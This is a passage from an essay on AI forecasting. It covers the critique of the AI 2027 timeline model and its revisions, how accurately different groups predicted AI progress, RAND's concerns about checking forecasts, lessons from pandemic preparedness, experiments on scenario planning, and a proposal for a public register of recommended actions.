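Critics also examined the model behind *AI 2027*, since a forecaster can get a date right for bad reasons. The best-known criticism is "A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models", published in June 2025 by a physicist who blogs as titotal. It mainly criticizes the version of the model in which each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last.

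If each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, the date of full automation depends little on how capable AI is today. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Growing from a one-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour one (a working year) takes about 11 doublings, or 60 × (1 − 0.9¹¹) = 41 months. If today's AI could manage only one-second tasks, it would need almost 12 more doublings, but the total would rise only to 55 months. If every doubling took six months, starting from one-second tasks would add nearly six years.

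titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's past measurements badly, and that a graph the project had shared didn't match the model. Lifland accepted that the graph was wrong and made some corrections, but still defended faster-than-exponential growth. The faulty graph later complicated the grading. By early 2026, time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model that matched the story's dates, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph. The same measurements were therefore either on schedule or well behind, depending on which curve counted as the prediction.

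On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model. Its forecast for the full automation of coding was about three years later than the old model's, mostly because the project assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. By August, Lifland and colleagues thought that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what horizon would be long enough to automate coding. They added one method based on AI companies' revenue and another based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

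The programming method is simple enough to check by hand. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast in August 2026, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts full automation in May 2028. If the speed-up in August was only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly a lower bound, the same calculation gives the spring of 2030.

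All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. Less than three months later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was therefore making progress about 1.7 times as fast, a level *AI 2027* reaches five months later. Under even the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of this had been less than 4 percent. They considered several explanations for the error but reached no strong conclusion. METR's range was wide, and the model would look much less wrong if the true figure were at the low end.

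Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that could replace a company's programmers moved about two years earlier within one year. It was late 2029 when the new model came out, mid-2028 in April (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*), and November 2027 in August. By November, all the forecasters expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers, a harder milestone, to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

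Some of these changes came from new measurements and some from judgement. In April, for instance, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon needed for full automation of coding from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. If the time horizon doubles every four months, as he estimates, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

titotal found real faults in the model, and the authors replaced it with one that gave later dates. New evidence then led them to return to roughly the dates the faulty model had given. Even if the intelligence explosion begins in 2027, that will be little evidence that the original curve was right. The authors deserve credit for publishing their revisions, but a government can't stop and restart a two-year hardware programme each time the forecasts change.

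### Who underestimated progress

Todd also scored other forecasts for the past 18 months and found that almost everyone had expected AI to improve too slowly. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

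Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

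Todd was more optimistic than most but still gave mathematics of that kind only a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. He expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. Like most forecasters, he correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

He rates *AI 2027* as one of the most accurate forecasts, partly because its scenario unfolds faster than its authors' median forecasts.

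Forecasters have guessed too high as well as too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88 percent by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81. The same respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Todd attributes many of his own errors to one mistake. In early 2025 he didn't know whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. If other forecasters did the same, their many errors share a cause and are closer to one piece of evidence than to a dozen.

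### What RAND thinks is wrong with the checks

Forecasts of revenue or test scores can soon be checked against results. According to Sarma and colleagues, no forecast of AGI has been checked yet, and someone who is good at predicting next year's test scores may be bad at predicting AGI. They cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts. They also see no evidence yet on whether to give more weight to AI researchers, who know the technology, or to superforecasters, who know how to forecast. One experiment from 2021 to 2023 gives a hint, since both groups underestimated AI's test scores but only the researchers had improved by the second year. Todd's results suggest that superforecasters still underestimate AI.

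Tests also become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, a test of expert knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86 percent in 2023, close to human experts. After that, the best models' scores barely differed. The questions may also have been in the models' training data. When researchers hid one of the answer options on MMLU, GPT-4 reproduced it 57 percent of the time.

AI companies are sometimes involved in the tests used to measure their models. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a model's score. This is a reason for some caution about FrontierMath scores, but not for doubting AI's progress in mathematics, because AI has since solved hundreds of open problems whose answers nobody had.

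Forecasters and people at AI companies also share social circles and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes. The RAND report shows how few people and companies are involved, since Kokotajlo, Cotra and Narayanan all gave feedback on it, and AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of it.

A forecast can also change what it predicts. Moore's Law began as an observation about how quickly chips were improving, and chip makers then adopted it as a schedule because they expected to fall behind if they missed it. A forecast that AGI will arrive early might likewise attract investment that brings it sooner. A warning can make what it predicts less likely. If *AI 2027* had persuaded governments to stop the AI race in 2026, graders would have marked its later chapters as wrong.

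Sarma and colleagues want independent teams to rebuild the influential models, vary their assumptions and look for ways the predictions could fail. titotal's critique was a check of this kind, though by one blogger rather than a team. Sarma and colleagues also want regular tournaments on questions that will be settled within 6 to 24 months, so that forecasters with good records can be given more weight. They want outside organisations to keep writing new tests and to keep some questions secret.

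These remedies would mostly improve predictions of events. Another of their proposals, more relevant to preparation, is to ask forecasters how a probability would change if somebody acted. For example, forecasters could estimate how likely a pause is if the United States pays for sensors next year, and how likely it is otherwise. Only one of those two futures will happen, so a single answer can't be checked completely, but a forecaster who answers many such questions would build up a record.

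### From influenza to COVID

Pandemics provide better evidence on whether advance action helps. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but British planners did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread. Mengesha and colleagues say that this made the response to Covid-19 ineffective. This is broadly true of the attempt to contain the virus, but several of the preparations for influenza were still useful.

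Britain's 2011 influenza strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new pandemic virus from spreading. The government therefore prepared to treat large numbers of sick people, but not to test widely or trace contacts. In March 2020 it stopped tracing contacts in the community because it couldn't keep up. Its stockpiled influenza drugs were useless against a coronavirus. Its stockpiled protective equipment helped in the first weeks but included no gowns, which government advisers had recommended in 2019 that it add.

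Other measures depended less on which virus caused the pandemic. Officials had drafted emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic, and it became a basis for the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within days. A network of family doctors that monitored influenza also began testing for the new virus.

Research plans carried over best to Covid-19. After the 2009 influenza pandemic, the government had paid researchers to design studies and keep them on hold until the next pandemic. One of these, a trial of steroids for severe influenza, helped to save many lives by contributing to the RECOVERY trial, which found in June 2020 that the steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among Covid-19 patients on ventilators by about a third.

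British officials had also rehearsed for something closer to COVID. In a 2016 exercise called Alice, participants discussed quarantine and contact tracing for an imagined outbreak of MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus. A larger influenza exercise that year, Cygnus, led to 22 recommendations, of which the government had fully carried out eight by June 2020. Officials identified some of the right actions through these exercises, but the government often failed to take them. A reviewer who asked only whether officials had predicted COVID would miss this.

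This is still one country and one disease, and nobody knows how Britain would have done without any plans.

### Experiments on scenario planning

Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf tested a scenario planning exercise in an experiment with 252 management students, published in 2013. Students who went through the exercise were less influenced by how a choice was worded and made better decisions than those who didn't. But the students were working on a classroom case, and the experiment couldn't show whether their decisions would have turned out well years later.

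In 2015 Shardul Phadnis and colleagues published field experiments with professionals who were judging long-term investments in transport. Using several scenarios did not change the professionals' overall confidence, but it did make them prefer more flexible investments, which is sensible under deep uncertainty. They also thought better or worse of an investment depending on how it fared in the scenario they had just considered, so whoever chooses the scenarios may be able to influence the decision.

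Other results are less favourable. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts work through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan, and afterwards the probabilities they gave to the possible futures often added up to more than 100 percent. Someone who has just read vivid stories about an AI race, a pause and a plateau might likewise give them probabilities of 60, 40 and 30 percent. In 2019 Paul Goodwin and colleagues found that giving people optimistic and pessimistic scenarios could worsen their demand forecasts and their decisions about how much to produce.

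None of these experiments tested whether scenarios help people find actions that must start early. If 40 percent of teams that only read about and discuss a crisis notice an important gap, compared with 60 percent of teams that play it out, a researcher would need about 97 teams of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. RAND has already run hundreds of exercises, so it could run a test this large.

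### Registering the advice

Scenario writers could also start now to test their own recommendations. When they publish a scenario, they would list the actions it recommends in a public register, much as medical researchers register a trial before they run it. Each entry would say who should act and by when, what would make the action necessary, and how to tell whether it works. The entries might look like this, with invented probabilities:

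| Action | Start by | Needed if | Chance of need by 2032 | Works if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a device that restricts a data centre to approved models | Mid-2027 | The United States and China negotiate a pause | 15% | A hired team can't train a model on the restricted chips undetected |
| Register AI chips and their owners | Now | A government has to locate most of its country's chips | 50% | Surprise inspections find the chips where the register puts them |
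| Prepare to protect model weights from governments | Now | A government tries to steal the weights of a leading model | 60% | Professional attackers fail to steal a test model |

People who had no part in writing the scenario would review the register on fixed dates, perhaps in 2029 and 2032, or sooner if one of RAND's triggers fired. For each action, they would check whether anyone took it, whether it was needed and whether it worked.

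Advice to prepare an action can be sound even if the action is never needed. If a register lists ten independent actions, each with a 15 percent chance of being needed, there is about a one in five chance (0.85¹⁰) that none will be needed. If the writers had given each action a 50 percent chance and none were needed, that would be very strong evidence that they had exaggerated the danger.

The reviewers would also have to allow for actions that prevent the event they were meant to address. A company with excellent security may never have a model stolen, which could make the security look unnecessary. The third entry in the table therefore includes attempted thefts as well as successful ones.

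Judging whether an action worked will be hardest, because nobody can see what would have happened without it. Hired attackers can test a device directly. For other measures, reviewers could compare companies or countries that acted early with those that waited, though the early ones may also have been more careful in other ways. A funder with more good proposals than money could choose among them by lottery, which would allow a fairer comparison between those funded and those not.

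One way to test the scenario method itself is to have a second group of experts draw up a list of actions for the same problem, with the same time and budget but without writing a scenario. Reviewers would judge both lists without knowing which group wrote each. Some actions, such as verification, would probably appear on both lists, and the reviewers could compare their starting dates to see which group had left enough time.
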